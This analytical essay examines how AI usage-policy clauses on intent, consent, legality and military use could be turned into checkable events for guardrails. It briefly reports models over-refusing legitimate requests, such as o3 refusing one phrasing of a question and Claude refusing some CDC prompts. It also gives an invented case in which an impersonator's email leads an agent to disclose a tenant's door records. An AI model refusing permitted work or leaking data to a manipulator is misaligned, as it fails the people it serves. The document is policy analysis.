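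Another of Anscombe's examples helps explain why failed plans are a particular problem. A man shops from a list while a detective follows him and writes down what he buys. If butter is on the list and the man buys margarine, the man has made a mistake but the detective's record is correct. An auditor who settles an outcome event is in the detective's position. The auditor can establish what happened, but when a plan goes wrong, that is a poor guide to what the plan was.

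The argument rules out only an exact match. An outcome event could still agree with the clause in most cases, which might be enough for a guardrail.

### A treaty that defines weapons by purpose

The negotiators of the Chemical Weapons Convention had to ban weapons made from chemicals that industry needs. Armies used chlorine as a weapon in the First World War, yet the world now produces more than 55 million tonnes of it a year, according to *What is a chemical weapon?*, an article on the arms-control blog The Trench.

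The negotiators' solution was to define the weapon by its purpose. In the treaty text published by the OPCW, which implements the Convention, every toxic chemical is a chemical weapon unless it is intended for a permitted purpose. The permitted purposes are peaceful uses such as industry and medicine, protection against chemical weapons, military uses that don't depend on toxicity, and law enforcement. This rule, known as the general purpose criterion, covers chemicals that nobody has invented yet, which a list could not do. Purpose also matters for riot-control agents such as tear gas. The OPCW's *What Is A Chemical Weapon?* explains that police may use them, but armies may not use them as a method of warfare.

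Under the Convention, a chemical must be intended for a permitted purpose, and its type and quantity must be consistent with that purpose. *Fundamental Provisions*, by NACWC, India's authority for the treaty, describes the second requirement as an objective element that protects against abuse of the intent element. If a small laboratory says that its 50 tonnes of phosgene are for research, an inspector can judge that claim by the quantity, without knowing what the director intends.

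The treaty also has three lists of chemicals, called schedules, to guide declarations and inspections. The text states that the schedules do not define chemical weapons, and chlorine is not on any of them. Even so, The Trench reports that Russia tends to emphasise the schedules over the general purpose criterion. Similarly, if a designer adopts an observable substitute for purpose, people may start to treat the substitute as the definition.

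Quantity can also help distinguish deception from legitimate uses. One resignation statement in a mayor's name is consistent with satire, while 40,000 personalized emails to donors, each with a payment link, are not. But a fraudster may need only one email, so a small quantity is weaker evidence of a harmless purpose than it is for most chemicals. Developers also usually see little beyond the conversation, whereas treaty inspectors can enter a factory.

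### Intent as evidence of what will happen

One reply to the argument is that intent matters because people who mean harm are more likely to cause it. A predictor of outcomes would then take intent into account anyway, and H wouldn't need to mention it.

Suppose a user asks for an email that reads as if a particular company's finance director had written it. Most people who ask for this are assistants or ghostwriters. H is the event that, within 60 days, the company pays at least $1,000 to an account that the director has not approved. With invented numbers, 1 in 1,000 requesters means fraud, and the probability of H is 20% for them and 0.01% for everyone else. The overall estimate is:

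0.001 × 0.20 + 0.999 × 0.0001 ≈ 0.0003, or 0.03%

The rare fraudsters account for two thirds of this risk. The user then asks how to stop the director from noticing a changed account number. If this raises the chance of fraud to 30%, the estimate becomes:

0.30 × 0.20 + 0.70 × 0.0001 ≈ 0.06, or 6%

With an absolute threshold of 1%, the guardrail would release the email before the second question and withhold it afterwards, so it does respond to intent. However, the second question can have this effect only if fraudsters are about 430 times as likely as other requesters to ask it, and careful fraudsters won't ask it.

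Evidence of intent matters much less under a relative threshold. Suppose fraudsters would succeed 15% of the time with an email they wrote themselves, and the risk from other users is the same with or without the model. Answering raises the log-odds of H by 0.18 before the second question and by 0.30 after it, although the probability of H has grown 200-fold. The rise depends mainly on how much the email helps a fraudster, because fraudsters cause most of the risk in both cases. A threshold of 0.1 would block the email even before the second question, when 999 out of 1,000 requesters are harmless.

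The estimate and the clause also give different results for some individual users. If the company's bank has frozen all payments for 60 days, the probability of H is zero, but a fraudster who doesn't know this still violates Google's clause by impersonating the director in order to deceive. An honest assistant who saves the draft in a badly secured mailbox might create a 6% risk of H without violating the clause. A guardrail meant only to prevent losses can reasonably release the fraudster's email and withhold the assistant's. But it would be wrong to close the assistant's account and leave the fraudster's open, since the fraudster will probably try again.

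### Intent as the event itself

Another reply is to let H be a latent statement about the user's purpose, such as "this user wants the email in order to deceive somebody". Like other claims about unobservable things, it can have a probability, but Bengio and colleagues add that a broad pattern of evidence, not just its wording, must anchor its meaning.

This version of H doesn't work with a relative threshold. The user already has the purpose before the model answers, so the probability of a deceptive purpose is the same whether the system answers or abstains, and the guardrail never blocks anything. Adding "and the model writes the email" to H doesn't help, because abstaining then makes H impossible, as it does for content events. The designer therefore needs an absolute threshold, such as withholding the email if the chance of a deceptive purpose is at least 10%.

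The predictor's estimates are also hard to check. Suppose it estimates that each of 1,000 requesters has a 30% chance of intending fraud. If that is correct and fraudsters succeed 20% of the time, about 60 of the requests will lead to losses. But 600 fraudsters who succeed 10% of the time, or 150 who succeed 40% of the time, would also cause about 60 losses, so the predictor could be wrong about purpose by a factor of two and still forecast the losses correctly.

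Researchers often use labels to represent intent. *Paved with True Intents* (2026) tests safety classifiers that infer a user's intent before deciding whether a request is harmful, including versions with human-written and synthetic intents. The classifiers' instructions describe intent as "a kind of summary of the user request", but an accurate summary of a request can still be wrong about the person who wrote it. *MALicious INTent Dataset and Inoculating LLMs for Enhanced Disinformation Detection* (2026) similarly scores models on whether they detect the specific malicious intents that a dataset's labels assign to a text, so high accuracy means that a model agrees with the labels.

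A researcher could identify intent more accurately by assigning purposes to volunteers. For instance, half could receive secret instructions to plan a mock fraud, and the other half could write training material. The researcher would know each volunteer's purpose, but volunteers may not behave like criminals. A predictor that works when half the users are fraudsters may also do badly when only 1 in 1,000 is.

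Another option is to investigate a random sample of real users. Anscombe gives some reason to think this could work, because she treats intention as an order among the things a person does, not as a private thought added to them. Somebody who has the email written, opens a bank account in a false name and looks up when the director is on holiday has taken steps that make most sense together as a fraud. But investigating users this way would be very intrusive, and it would miss people who gave up before taking further steps. A judgement about purpose is therefore probably more useful as evidence in a forecast of losses, which records can eventually test, than as H.

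### Judging the answer instead of the user

OpenAI has tried to make its models depend less on guesses about purpose. In *From Hard Refusals to Safe-Completions*, Yuan, Sriskandarajah and colleagues (2025) describe the method OpenAI used to train GPT-5. Its earlier models learned either to comply fully or to refuse, depending on the intent a prompt implied. Yuan and colleagues show how fragile this was with two prompts that asked for the same details about igniting a pyrotechnic material from a distance. OpenAI's o3 answered the drier, more technical prompt in full and refused the blunter one. Yet OpenAI's *From hard refusals to safe-completions* points out that a person asking about this could be preparing a firework display or building explosives.

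Under the new method, a grader gives each answer a helpfulness score and a safety score, both from 0 to 1, and the model's reward is the product of the two. With invented scores, a detailed answer might get 1.0 × 0.2 = 0.2, a bare refusal 0.1 × 1.0 = 0.1, and general guidance that refers the user to professional standards 0.6 × 1.0 = 0.6. The model therefore learns to give the general guidance.

OpenAI also rewrote its rule on illegal activity, which used to depend on whether the user was seeking advice or instructions for wrongdoing. It now depends on whether the answer would make harm materially easier to carry out. A model may describe the common methods of car thieves in broad terms, for example. Intent still matters if the user states it. If somebody says they want to blow up a building, the model should refuse even general information that it would give to others.

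Yuan and colleagues tested the method on about 9,000 safety-related prompts from ChatGPT, with four answers per prompt from each model. A grading model sorted the prompts into benign, malicious and dual-use, meaning that the intent was unclear. The researchers compared two versions of a model similar to o4-mini that differed only in their safety training. The new training made answers to dual-use prompts safer and had little effect on the safety of the others. They also compared o3 with GPT-5 Thinking, and found GPT-5 Thinking safer by 9 percentage points on dual-use prompts and 10 on malicious ones.

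Human reviewers, who did not see OpenAI's policy, compared answers to another 2,000 prompts. For the o4-mini pair, they rated 90% of answers safe under the new training and 87% under the old. They found the new answer more helpful in 53% of comparisons and the old one in 30%. Unsafe answers also became less harmful. On 620 prompts related to biological risks, the grader rated 14.7% of GPT-5 Thinking's unsafe answers as moderately or highly harmful, compared with 42.7% of o3's.

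The o4-mini pair is the better evidence for the method, because GPT-5 Thinking differs from o3 in much more than its safety training. The main gain in the o4-mini pair was in helpfulness. None of these figures measures what users later did with the answers, so the safety score is closer to a measure of content events than of outcomes.

Later work found problems with relying on general answers. *OpenSafeIntent* (Uppaal, Lyu and colleagues, 2026) tested 20 models on 115 sets of prompts written with the help of AI models. Each set presents one task with a benign, a dual-use and a malicious purpose, and adds four paraphrases of the dual-use version. Many models gave a safe answer for one purpose and an unsafe one for another, and small changes in wording also changed the results. Answers that stayed on the risky topic but left out the details were often unsafe, since an explanation of how something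 works can reveal its weak points. Models did much better when they turned the request into a safer task and gave concrete help with it. Four annotators checked that the prompts conveyed the right purposes, but there were no real users whose purposes a model could misjudge.

Other developments have kept or restored a role for refusals and for evidence about the user. *ALTSTEER* (2026) keeps the boundary between answering and refusing but aims to make refusals more constructive. OpenAI reports in its *Safety overview* (2026) that it trained GPT-6 Astra to apply a more conservative boundary, covering more dual-use risks, to users flagged as potentially high risk. Like the fraudster's second question, such a flag changes the estimate of what the person will do with an answer.

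Safe completions also offer little help with the clauses on deception. A model can leave the dangerous details out of the answer about fireworks, but the finance director's email may not contain any. General advice on how directors write would do little for the assistant, and the full email would help the fraudster as much as the assistant. To treat them differently, a system needs some evidence about who is asking or why.

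### Anthropic's narrower political ban

Anthropic's rules on politics have shifted from banning a whole type of content towards banning deception. Its June 2024 policy prohibited users from promoting a candidate, party or issue, and from lobbying officials. The policy covered campaign speeches whether or not they were honest, so a checker could often apply it just by reading the text.

In August 2025, Anthropic announced that it would replace its broad ban with a prohibition on uses that deceive people, disrupt democratic processes, or involve voter and campaign targeting. It explained that the ban had been a response to unknown risks, but that users had found it limited policy research, civic education and political writing. From 15 September 2025, when the change took effect, a volunteer could ask Claude for an honest speech supporting a candidate, but Anthropic had to distinguish that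 speech from a deceptive one.

The current section on democratic processes no longer mentions voter targeting, and it prohibits much of the deception without referring to purpose. For instance, it forbids mass automated calls that conceal their artificial origin, and synthetic media that fabricates statements by candidates and is "not disclosed as synthetic". An observer can see that a disclosure is missing without knowing why. These rules are easier to turn into events than Google's phrase "in order to deceive", although they also apply to satirists who forget to label their work.

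The prohibition on content "designed to suppress voter turnout" through deception or intimidation still depends on purpose. Suppose a leaflet truthfully tells residents that armed police will be at their polling station. One author might want to reassure nervous voters, and another might want to scare people with unpaid fines into staying home. Even if turnout falls by the same amount in both cases, only the second author has violated the rule.

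## Authorisation, consent and who the user is

Suppose a forum moderator and an official at a government ministry each paste the same 500 posts into Claude and ask which ones insult the president. Claude could give both of them the same list, and both may want it so they can remove the insults. Only the official's request breaks Anthropic's rules, because the official works for a government. Anthropic allows content moderation but forbids users to identify "specific content to censor on behalf of a government organization".

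Many other clauses also depend on facts about the user, or on somebody's permission, that don't appear in the answer.

### Four conditions that an answer doesn't show

| Condition | Example | Who can confirm it | Possible record |
|---|---|---|---|
| Permission from the person affected | OpenAI's rule on using someone's likeness | The person pictured | A signed release |
| Permission from the developer | OpenAI's rule on national security uses | OpenAI | A written approval |
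| A professional licence | OpenAI's rule on tools that give tailored advice | The licensing body | A public register |
| Not belonging to an excluded group | Anthropic's rules on banned users and unsupported regions | Anthropic | Account and location data |

OpenAI forbids using a person's photorealistic image or voice "in ways that could confuse authenticity" without that person's consent. If an actor signs a release for a realistic double, the clause does not apply, even if the double fools every viewer. The clause does not specify who can consent for someone who has died.

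OpenAI's licence rule requires "appropriate involvement" by a licensed professional. Anyone can look up a lawyer in a register, but the register doesn't show whether the lawyer read the advice. The same clause forbids users to claim that the AI itself holds a licence, and a checker can usually tell from the answer alone whether it makes that claim.

Rules that exclude groups of users often have little to do with the harm an answer could cause. A banned user who opens a second account to ask for a spreadsheet formula breaks Anthropic's rules, although the formula harms nobody. Such exclusions can be expensive for the developer. Anthropic's chief executive, Amodei (2026), says in *Statement from Dario Amodei on our discussions with the Department of War* that the company gave up several hundred million dollars in revenue by cutting off firms linked to the Chinese Communist Party.

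### Tracking people

Google forbids content that "tracks or monitors people without their consent". The preceding item in its policy covers the use of personal data or biometrics without "legally-required consent", so consent matters there only where the law requires it. The tracking item has no such limit, although Google's general exceptions, such as the one for public benefit, still apply.

Anthropic's usage policy has a nine-item section on surveillance, censorship and law enforcement. Its main tracking item protects people and their property, and covers their location, online activities, communications and associations. It also covers the analysis of old data, so a user who sorts last year's phone records by the places one person visited is tracking that person under this item.

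The section ends with exceptions for tracking that people have agreed to, anonymised analysis, journalism and several other activities, but they hold only if the activities "are not used for the purposes prohibited above". A reporter who uses public flight records to follow a minister's private jet is doing journalism, but is also tracking a person's property without consent, so the condition seems to cancel the exception. Anthropic presumably wants to allow ordinary reporting, but a designer would have to decide which rule takes priority.

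Some uses remain prohibited even if the people affected consent. Anthropic forbids users to sort people by religion or political opinion using their biometric data, and makes no exception for people who agree. OpenAI forbids inferring employees' emotions at work unless there is a medical or safety reason. Leaving out an exception for consent makes sense here, since employees may agree because they fear losing their jobs. Anthropic's rule against scoring people's trustworthiness "without notification or their consent" is less clear. It could mean that notifying people is enough, or that the user must both notify them and get their consent.

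Meta's September 2026 rules for its AI glasses forbid developers to "surreptitiously collect recognizable audio or video content" or to help users hide the light that shows when the glasses are recording. These rules require openness rather than consent, since a passer-by who notices the light hasn't agreed to be recorded. Developers also may not use the glasses' sensors to identify people by face or voice unless Meta has approved the use, for example in an accessibility app. An app that names a blind user's friends as they enter a room would need Meta's approval even if the friends agreed. The exception doesn't mention the consent of the people recognised.

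The next table applies the three sets of rules, read literally, to four invented apps for Meta's glasses. In the Google and Anthropic columns, the app runs on that company's model.

| App | Google | Anthropic | Meta's glasses rules |
|---|---|---|---|
| Names a blind user's friends by face, with the friends' agreement | No violation | No violation | Violation, unless Meta approved it |
| Counts passers-by with the recording light on and keeps no images | Violation if counting is "monitoring" | No violation, because the analysis is anonymous | Probably no violation |
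| Follows a minister's jet through public flight records | Violation, unless the public benefit outweighs the harm | Unclear | Probably no violation, because it uses no sensors |
| Secretly shows a parent where a 15-year-old is | Violation | Violation | Unclear, because the rule on secret collection mentions only audio and video |

### Consent as a recorded fact

A tracking clause is much easier to check if it requires a record of consent. For instance, the prohibited event could be an app showing somebody the location of Ana's phone during March 2027 when the app's consent log contains no agreement from Ana covering that viewer and that time. An auditor can settle this from the consent log and a log of what the app showed, without knowing why anybody wanted to see the location.

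This event can be checked, but it isn't an outcome predicate. Showing the location is a conduct element, and the lack of Ana's agreement is a circumstance element. The later state of the world may be the same whether or not she agreed, with the viewer knowing where she was on Tuesday evening.

The log still exists in April, so its contents are part of the later state of the world, but an event defined by those contents would be about the log instead of Ana's consent. If a violent partner forces Ana to tap "agree", the log contains an agreement even though she did not consent. Bengio and colleagues' distinction between harm and recorded harm applies here too.

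A true outcome event might be that somebody who saw Ana's location assaults her within 90 days. Defining the harm this way would miss most of what the clause forbids, because most secret tracking doesn't end in an assault. It would also include assaults by people whom Ana had allowed to see her location. The clause protects Ana's control over who knows where she is, and secret tracking takes that control away even if nothing else happens to her.

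A consent record still helps a predictor, because the system can look up a fact it would otherwise have to guess. Suppose a user asks for code that displays a phone's location on a map. Suppose also, with invented numbers, that there is a 60% chance the user will track a phone with it within a month, and that 5% of people who do this lack the owner's consent. The probability of tracking without consent is then 0.60 × 0.05 = 3%. If the system checks the records and finds valid consent, the probability falls to zero. If it finds none, and the owner is unlikely to consent later, the probability rises to about 60%. Under an absolute threshold of 10%, the system would provide the code before the check, but afterwards would refuse it to users without recorded consent.

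The log needs to record more than whether someone consented. A driver who lets an employer track a company van during working hours hasn't agreed to tracking on a Saturday off, and people can change their minds. A developer usually can't see any of this in the conversation.

### Proving identity outside the conversation

Anybody can type "I am a security tester", so developers settle some questions of identity outside the conversation. Anthropic has a Cyber Verification Program and a Life Sciences Verification Program, each with its own eligibility criteria. Users who qualify get access with "adjusted safeguards".

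Anthropic's prohibitions are the same for verified security testers. A verified tester who breaks into a stranger's server still violates the intrusion clauses, which require the owner's authorisation. An unverified tester who has the owner's permission complies with the clauses, but a safeguard may block the work. Some testers therefore need permission from both the system's owner and Anthropic.

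Verification, like other evidence about a user's intent, matters much less under a relative threshold than under an absolute one. Suppose users ask for code that exploits a software flaw, and H is a successful attack by the user within a month. In this invented example, 1 in 1,000 unverified users is an attacker, compared with 1 in 50,000 verified users, and the code raises an attacker's chance of success from 5% to 10%. If the model answers, the probability of H is 100 in a million for an unverified user and 2 in a million for a verified one. An absolute threshold of 50 in a million therefore blocks only unverified users. But the answer doubles the risk for both groups, which raises the log-odds by about 0.69, so a relative threshold of 0.1 blocks everyone. A designer who wants verification to matter needs an absolute threshold or a more generous relative threshold for verified users.

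In government contracts, Anthropic can also change the rules themselves to suit a customer's "public mission and legal authorities", if it judges that the remaining restrictions and safeguards are adequate. According to the U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California's *Order on Cross Motions for Summary Judgment* (2026), by January 2026 the terms for the US defence department allowed foreign intelligence analysis, offensive cyber operations and some intelligence collection. The order also describes how, in 2025, the Centers for Disease Control and Prevention, a US public health agency, used the ordinary commercial version of Claude without special arrangements, and Claude refused some of its prompts. Anthropic then worked with its partners and the government to provide suitable access.

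OpenAI grants exceptions case by case, after reviewing the partner, the proposed use, the safeguards and the partner's commitments. Each approval covers only that partner and use, under those conditions. Staff at an agency approved to translate intercepted messages, for example, can't rely on that approval to choose targets. A written approval is therefore much better evidence of what a user is authorised to do than a job title.

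In its *Principles for National Security Partnerships*, OpenAI says it expects to work with the United States and its allies, and that it considers a partner's democratic governance, protection of rights and oversight. Eligible partners still can't use its tools for mass domestic surveillance or to evade legal oversight. OpenAI expects its decisions to build up into a kind of "case law", which it plans to share within the company, so outsiders may find it hard to tell what the principles allow in practice.

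Knowing who the customer is also doesn't establish their purpose. OpenAI declines to separate offensive from defensive operations because the same capability can be used for either, depending on its "purpose, context, and intended effects".

### OpenAI's ban on "military and warfare"

OpenAI's rules on military work began as a ban on an activity and now depend mainly on who the customer is. As The Intercept reported, OpenAI removed "military and warfare" from its list of forbidden uses in January 2024. In its changelog entry for 10 January, OpenAI didn't mention the removal and said only that it had made the policies clearer and added guidance for particular services.

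The old ban applied to every customer. Read literally, the current approval rule means that an army office without approval violates the policy by asking for a packing list, while an approved office may get help with an attack. OpenAI's principles don't rule out offensive military operations. Meta, by contrast, still forbids developers to "facilitate military, warfare, or espionage activities" on its glasses platform, and that clause makes no exception for approved customers.

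### Anthropic's dispute with the defence department

The US defence department, which the Trump administration calls the Department of War, objected even to the looser terms Anthropic had given it. According to the U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California, the department told Anthropic in autumn 2025 to remove all its restrictions and accept "all lawful uses". Anthropic agreed to drop all but two, which covered lethal autonomous warfare and mass surveillance of Americans.

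On 24 February 2026, Defence Secretary Pete Hegseth gave Anthropic three days to accept. Amodei publicly refused on 26 February. The next day President Trump ordered every federal agency to stop using Anthropic's technology, and Hegseth announced that the department would designate the company a supply chain risk, a label that excludes a supplier from sensitive government systems. The department argued in a memorandum that Anthropic could disable or alter Claude during military operations. The court found that Anthropic had no technical means of doing this once the department had installed a model.

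Anthropic challenged the government in two courts, under different laws. On 27 August the district court ruled for Anthropic on most of its claims. It found that the government had unlawfully retaliated against Anthropic for the company's public criticism, and that Anthropic did not meet the relevant law's definition of a supply chain risk. That definition concerns an adversary who may "sabotage, maliciously introduce unwanted function, or otherwise subvert" a system.

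On 25 September a federal appeals court in Washington upheld a separate designation under a 2018 law, as ABC News' *Federal appeals court upholds Pentagon designation of Anthropic as supply chain risk* (2026) reported. According to Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Loses D.C. Circuit Case Over Claude Supply Label* (2026), which quotes the opinion, two of the three judges held that this law covers anyone who may manipulate a product to deny its function, and that the definition "turns on what Anthropic does, not why Anthropic does it". Judge Henderson dissented, arguing that verbs such as "sabotage" limit the law to subversive and deceptive acts. The judges thus disagreed about whether the definition has a mental element, a question that designers also face with many usage policy clauses.

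On 13 October, Anthropic asked the full appeals court to rehear the case, according to Clearinghouse's *Anthropic PBC v. United States Department of War*. The court had not decided by 20 November. Based on three earlier reversals, Morse (2026) predicted that day in *The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic’s Case Next?* that the court would probably agree. The designation under the 2018 law remains in place.

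### Actor, activity or outcome?

Both of the limits that Anthropic kept named activities, although its reasons for them concerned outcomes.

Amodei describes fully autonomous weapons as those that "take humans out of the loop entirely" and automate the selection and engagement of targets. An inspector could check whether a human is involved. But Amodei objects to these weapons because today's AI isn't reliable enough and would put troops and civilians at risk. A limit based on outcomes might instead have set a maximum error rate, such as one wrong target in 10,000 attacks, and allowed any system that met it. Amodei might accept a limit like this one day, because he writes in the statement that such weapons "may prove critical" to national defence and that Anthropic offered to help make them more reliable.

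More reliable models wouldn't remove the objection to mass surveillance, because the harm occurs when the system works well. Amodei is concerned that the government can legally buy records of people's movements and web browsing, and that AI can combine them into a detailed picture of anyone's life. A designer would have to say how many people must be monitored for surveillance to be "mass", and what counts as a detailed picture. The limit also specifies who is protected, so it didn't cover the same analysis of foreigners.

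Neither limit depended on which part of the department was using Claude. Amodei (2026) later wrote in *Where things stand with the Department of War* that the limits concerned "high-level usage areas" and not operational decisions. Emil Michael, the under secretary who negotiated for the department, told the court that Anthropic's leaders had said the department would have to call them in real time to request an exception. On his account, the limits would also have required the department to get the developer's permission. The court found no evidence that Anthropic had sought to restrict operational decisions beyond its usage policy.

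OpenAI's *Our agreement with the Department of War* (2026) quotes a clause that allows "all lawful purposes", but the agreement also includes several kinds of limit. The department may not use the system to "independently direct autonomous weapons" where law or department policy requires human control, so this limit depends on legal circumstances. Under language added in March, the system "shall not be intentionally used for domestic surveillance of U.S. persons and nationals". The word "intentionally" makes this limit depend on intent, so an analyst who collects thousands of Americans' records while looking for foreigners might not violate it. The department also affirmed that its intelligence agencies, such as the NSA, would not use the services without a new agreement. This limit depends on who the user is, and an auditor could check it from a list of accounts.

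A usage limit is of little use if nobody can check compliance. The U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California found that Anthropic's limits were purely contractual, and that the company could neither enforce them technically nor see the department's prompts. OpenAI says it can verify compliance because its models run only in the cloud, behind classifiers that it controls. It also argues that fully autonomous weapons would need a model on the device. It is easy to check where a model runs, but this doesn't reliably show whether the model is controlling a weapon, since a weapon with a data link might not need the model on board.

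### When an agent acts for somebody

Suppose a letting agency builds an agent on Claude that answers tenants' emails and can read the building's door records. A tenant's former partner writes to it, pretending to be the tenant, and asks when the flat's door opened this week. The agent replies with the times.

Both the agency and the former partner are users under Anthropic's policy, at least on a literal reading. The policy makes people who build or deploy an agent responsible for ensuring that its actions through tools, browsers and connected systems comply. The agency may have violated the tracking clause even though nobody there wanted to track the tenant, because that clause applies regardless of what the user knew or intended.

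OpenAI deals most directly with users who act through others in its rules on training rival models, which apply even if a user works "through someone acting on your behalf". It is unclear whether "someone" includes software. Meta's terms for its hosted models avoid this problem by making users responsible for whatever the system does on their behalf.

A harm event can be defined without deciding who is responsible. Whether "the former partner learned what time the door opened, and the tenant had not agreed" is true doesn't depend on which account the developer closes. But predicting the event still requires knowing whose permission counts. An AI agent may receive instructions from the agency, a tenant, a stranger's email, or text hidden on a web page. The agency can authorise access to the door records, but only the tenant can agree to let a former partner see them.

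Agents can also give consent. If Ana lets an agent install apps for her, it may accept a tracking agreement that she never sees. The log would then contain an agreement from her account, so the designer has to decide whether that counts as her consent. For data as sensitive as her location, it would be safer to require Ana to confirm the agreement herself.

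## Legality, required procedures and contested words

An answer often doesn't show whether the user's plan is legal, just as it often doesn't show whether there is consent. The same instructions can help with a lawful hobby in one country and a crime in another.

### Clauses that forbid whatever is illegal

All four developers forbid illegal uses in general terms. OpenAI bans "illicit activities, goods, or services", and Google bans content that facilitates "illegal activities or violations of law". Anthropic ends its list of illegal uses with violations of "any other applicable laws or regulations in your jurisdiction". Meta bans "any other criminal activity" in its Llama 4 policy, and its *Llama 4 Community License Agreement* separately requires users to obey trade laws.

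These clauses save the developers from listing every offence, but read literally, they also cover trivial ones. EU law sets a minimum letter height for most food labels, so a baker who uses Claude to design a label with letters that are slightly too small violates Anthropic's policy.

To turn such a clause into a yes-or-no event, a designer might use the statement "a competent court would find that the user broke the law", where a competent court is one with the authority to hear the case. Whether the statement is true can depend on the country. Germany has allowed adults to grow up to three cannabis plants at home since April 2024, while in France growing even one is a crime. A predictor therefore has to know where the plants will be, which may not be the country the user is writing from.

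Anthropic's phrase "your jurisdiction" implies that each user has only one. In its consumer terms, users instead promise to break no laws "applicable to those Inputs or Actions", but someone must still determine which laws apply. Anthropic avoids the problem for child safety by treating everyone under 18 as a minor wherever they live. Its other rules are less consistent. It forbids users to "illegally" produce controlled substances, but the item on facilitating prostitution doesn't include that word. A bookkeeper for a licensed German brothel may therefore violate the policy without breaking any law, unless the heading limits the item to illegal activity.

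Changes in the law cause a smaller problem. If a German user asked in March 2024 how to grow cannabis, the answer helped with a crime if the user planted at once, but not if they waited until May. The designer can specify that the court applies the law in force on the day of the act, but for a plan that will take years, the predictor then has to forecast legislation as well as the user's behaviour.

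Most offences never reach a court, so there is usually no ruling to check the prediction against. Defining H as a real ruling, such as "a court convicts this user within two years", instead of a hypothetical one would lead the guardrail to help people evade the police. Suppose a user asks how to hide 50 cannabis plants from the police, and the chance of a conviction is 0.4% without the advice and 0.1% with it. The answer makes H less likely, so a relative threshold would always release it, and an absolute threshold would be more likely to release it the better the advice was.

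The hypothetical version avoids this, but researchers can't observe its answer directly and can test it only on the cases that prosecutors choose to bring, which are probably clearer than the rest. Judges also disagree, as the appeals court did over Anthropic's designation as a supply chain risk. For disputed questions, a designer could ask how likely a randomly chosen panel of judges would be to find a violation.

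None of these repairs helps with unjust laws. In Thailand, insulting the king is punishable by up to 15 years in prison. If a Thai user asks for a satirical leaflet about the king, a competent court would probably find a violation, so H is true. Many people would say the harm is the prison sentence, not the leaflet. OpenAI forbids using its services to interfere with people's "exercise of human rights", so an official who uses ChatGPT to find the leaflet's author may violate the policy too.

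The designer could exclude laws that conflict with human rights treaties, but somebody would have to decide which laws those are. The designer would probably do better to leave general illegality out of H and define events for the injuries, thefts and other losses that good laws are meant to prevent. This would miss some offences whose harm is spread across many people, such as small-scale tax evasion.

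### Clauses that require a procedure

Some clauses allow an activity as long as the user follows a procedure. In October 2025, OpenAI prohibited the "automation of high-stakes decisions in sensitive areas without human review". The October 2026 revision changed "decisions" to "actions", which include transactions, submissions and other steps that materially affect a person's rights, safety or access to essential services. An agent that submits an asylum application without human review now clearly violates the rule, even though submitting a form is not a decision on the application. OpenAI describes the change as a clarification.

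Anthropic also requires the reviewer to have relevant training or experience, to "meaningfully review" the recommendation and to be able to change it. The person affected must be told that AI was used. In 2025 these requirements covered only consumer-facing outputs, according to Neowin's *Anthropic updates policy to tackle new agentic AI risks*. They now apply to anyone who uses Claude for such a recommendation, including an employer who ranks job applicants. They don't apply if the model only follows a fixed formula and makes no judgement about the individual.

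Google's clause covers automated decisions made without human supervision only if they have "a material detrimental impact on individual rights". "Supervision" may require less than "review", since a supervisor could watch overall statistics without opening individual files.

Meta has no comparable rule in its Llama 4 policy. The policy does forbid users to "fail to appropriately disclose to end users any known dangers" of their AI systems, and the same wording appears in Meta's *Acceptable Use Policy* for Llama 3. The word "known" limits this duty to dangers the user is aware of, so a company that never tests its chatbot will have little to disclose.

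The developers' rules on human review differ. A housing association might, for example, have a model rank 400 applications for 20 flats, let a clerk with no experience of housing approve the whole list in two minutes, and not tell the applicants about the model. The association could argue that this complies with OpenAI's and Google's rules. It would violate Anthropic's, because the clerk isn't qualified, the review wasn't meaningful and the applicants don't know that AI was involved.

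An auditor can check most of this. The designer could define the event as the association rejecting an application in March 2027 without a log entry from a qualified reviewer. "Meaningfully" is harder to check. The designer could require the reviewer to spend at least three minutes on each file, but a reviewer can leave a file open without reading it.

A breach may also harm nobody. Perhaps the model alone would wrongly reject 3% of eligible applicants, while tired reviewers who second-guess it would raise this to 5%. A predictor of wrongful rejections would then predict fewer of them if the association broke the rule. One argument for requiring review anyway is that the association doesn't know these rates in advance, and a reviewer limits the damage if the model is worse than expected. Another is that a rejected applicant should have a person to hold responsible. Anthropic lists accountability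 among its aims, and someone who shares that aim may regard even a correct rejection as a harm if nobody reviewed it.

A forecast is an indirect way to enforce such a rule. If the model abstains, there is no automated decision to review, so almost any ranking could exceed a relative threshold. It would be simpler for the association's software to hold each rejection letter until a qualified reviewer signs it.

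### Clauses that protect the developer

Anthropic prohibits using its models' outputs to train any AI model without its authorisation, while OpenAI prohibits this only for models "intended as alternatives to or substitutes for" its own models or services. If a shop uses Claude's labels without authorisation to train a small model that sorts customer complaints, it violates Anthropic's policy. Using ChatGPT's labels for the same project probably complies with OpenAI's policy, because the shop isn't trying to replace ChatGPT.

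OpenAI argues that training on its outputs can transfer capabilities without safeguards. This might justify an event about misuse of the resulting model, but the clause applies equally to a competitor that adds better safeguards than OpenAI's. Another clause, against "unsolicited safety testing", could increase the risk of harm if it discourages an outside researcher who would have found a serious flaw.

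These clauses are best left out of H. Otherwise H might be the event that somebody is seriously injured or a competitor obtains training data, and a single threshold would treat a 2% chance of the injury as no worse than a 2% chance of the competitor getting the data. The developer can still close the accounts of people who break these rules.

### Hateful, misleading and manipulative

Many clauses use words that people apply differently even when they agree on the facts. Google forbids content that facilitates "hatred or hate speech", and Anthropic forbids promoting "hateful behavior". OpenAI mentions hate only in connection with violence, and Meta's Llama 4 policy doesn't use the word, although it prohibits harassment and discrimination. A cruel joke about a religion could therefore violate Google's and Anthropic's policies, but could violate OpenAI's or Meta's only if it amounted to harassment.

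A true statement can be misleading. An advertisement might say that no patient in a drug trial died, without mentioning that the trial had 12 patients and lasted a week. Anthropic forbids "false or misleading information" on medical, health or science issues, so somebody has to decide how much an advertisement can leave out.

The word "manipulative" is even harder to apply. Anthropic forbids products that use "subliminal, manipulative, or deceptive techniques" to distort people's behaviour by impairing their decisions. If a gym asks an AI model to write emails to members who want to cancel, and the emails truthfully say how much their training partners will miss them, one person may see ordinary persuasion and another emotional blackmail.

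Bengio and colleagues explain that adding context can often turn an invalid statement into a valid one. For example, "this email is manipulative" could become "at least seven of these ten reviewers call this email manipulative". The new statement describes a definite event, but it is about the reviewers, and its value depends on who they are and how consistently they judge.

### OpenAI's definition of political campaigning

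A developer can also make a contested term more precise by saying which activities it covers. OpenAI's usage policy bans "political campaigning" without defining it, but OpenAI's *Political Campaigning Restrictions* defines it as generating or distributing "scaled campaign messaging" for or against a candidate, a party or a ballot measure.

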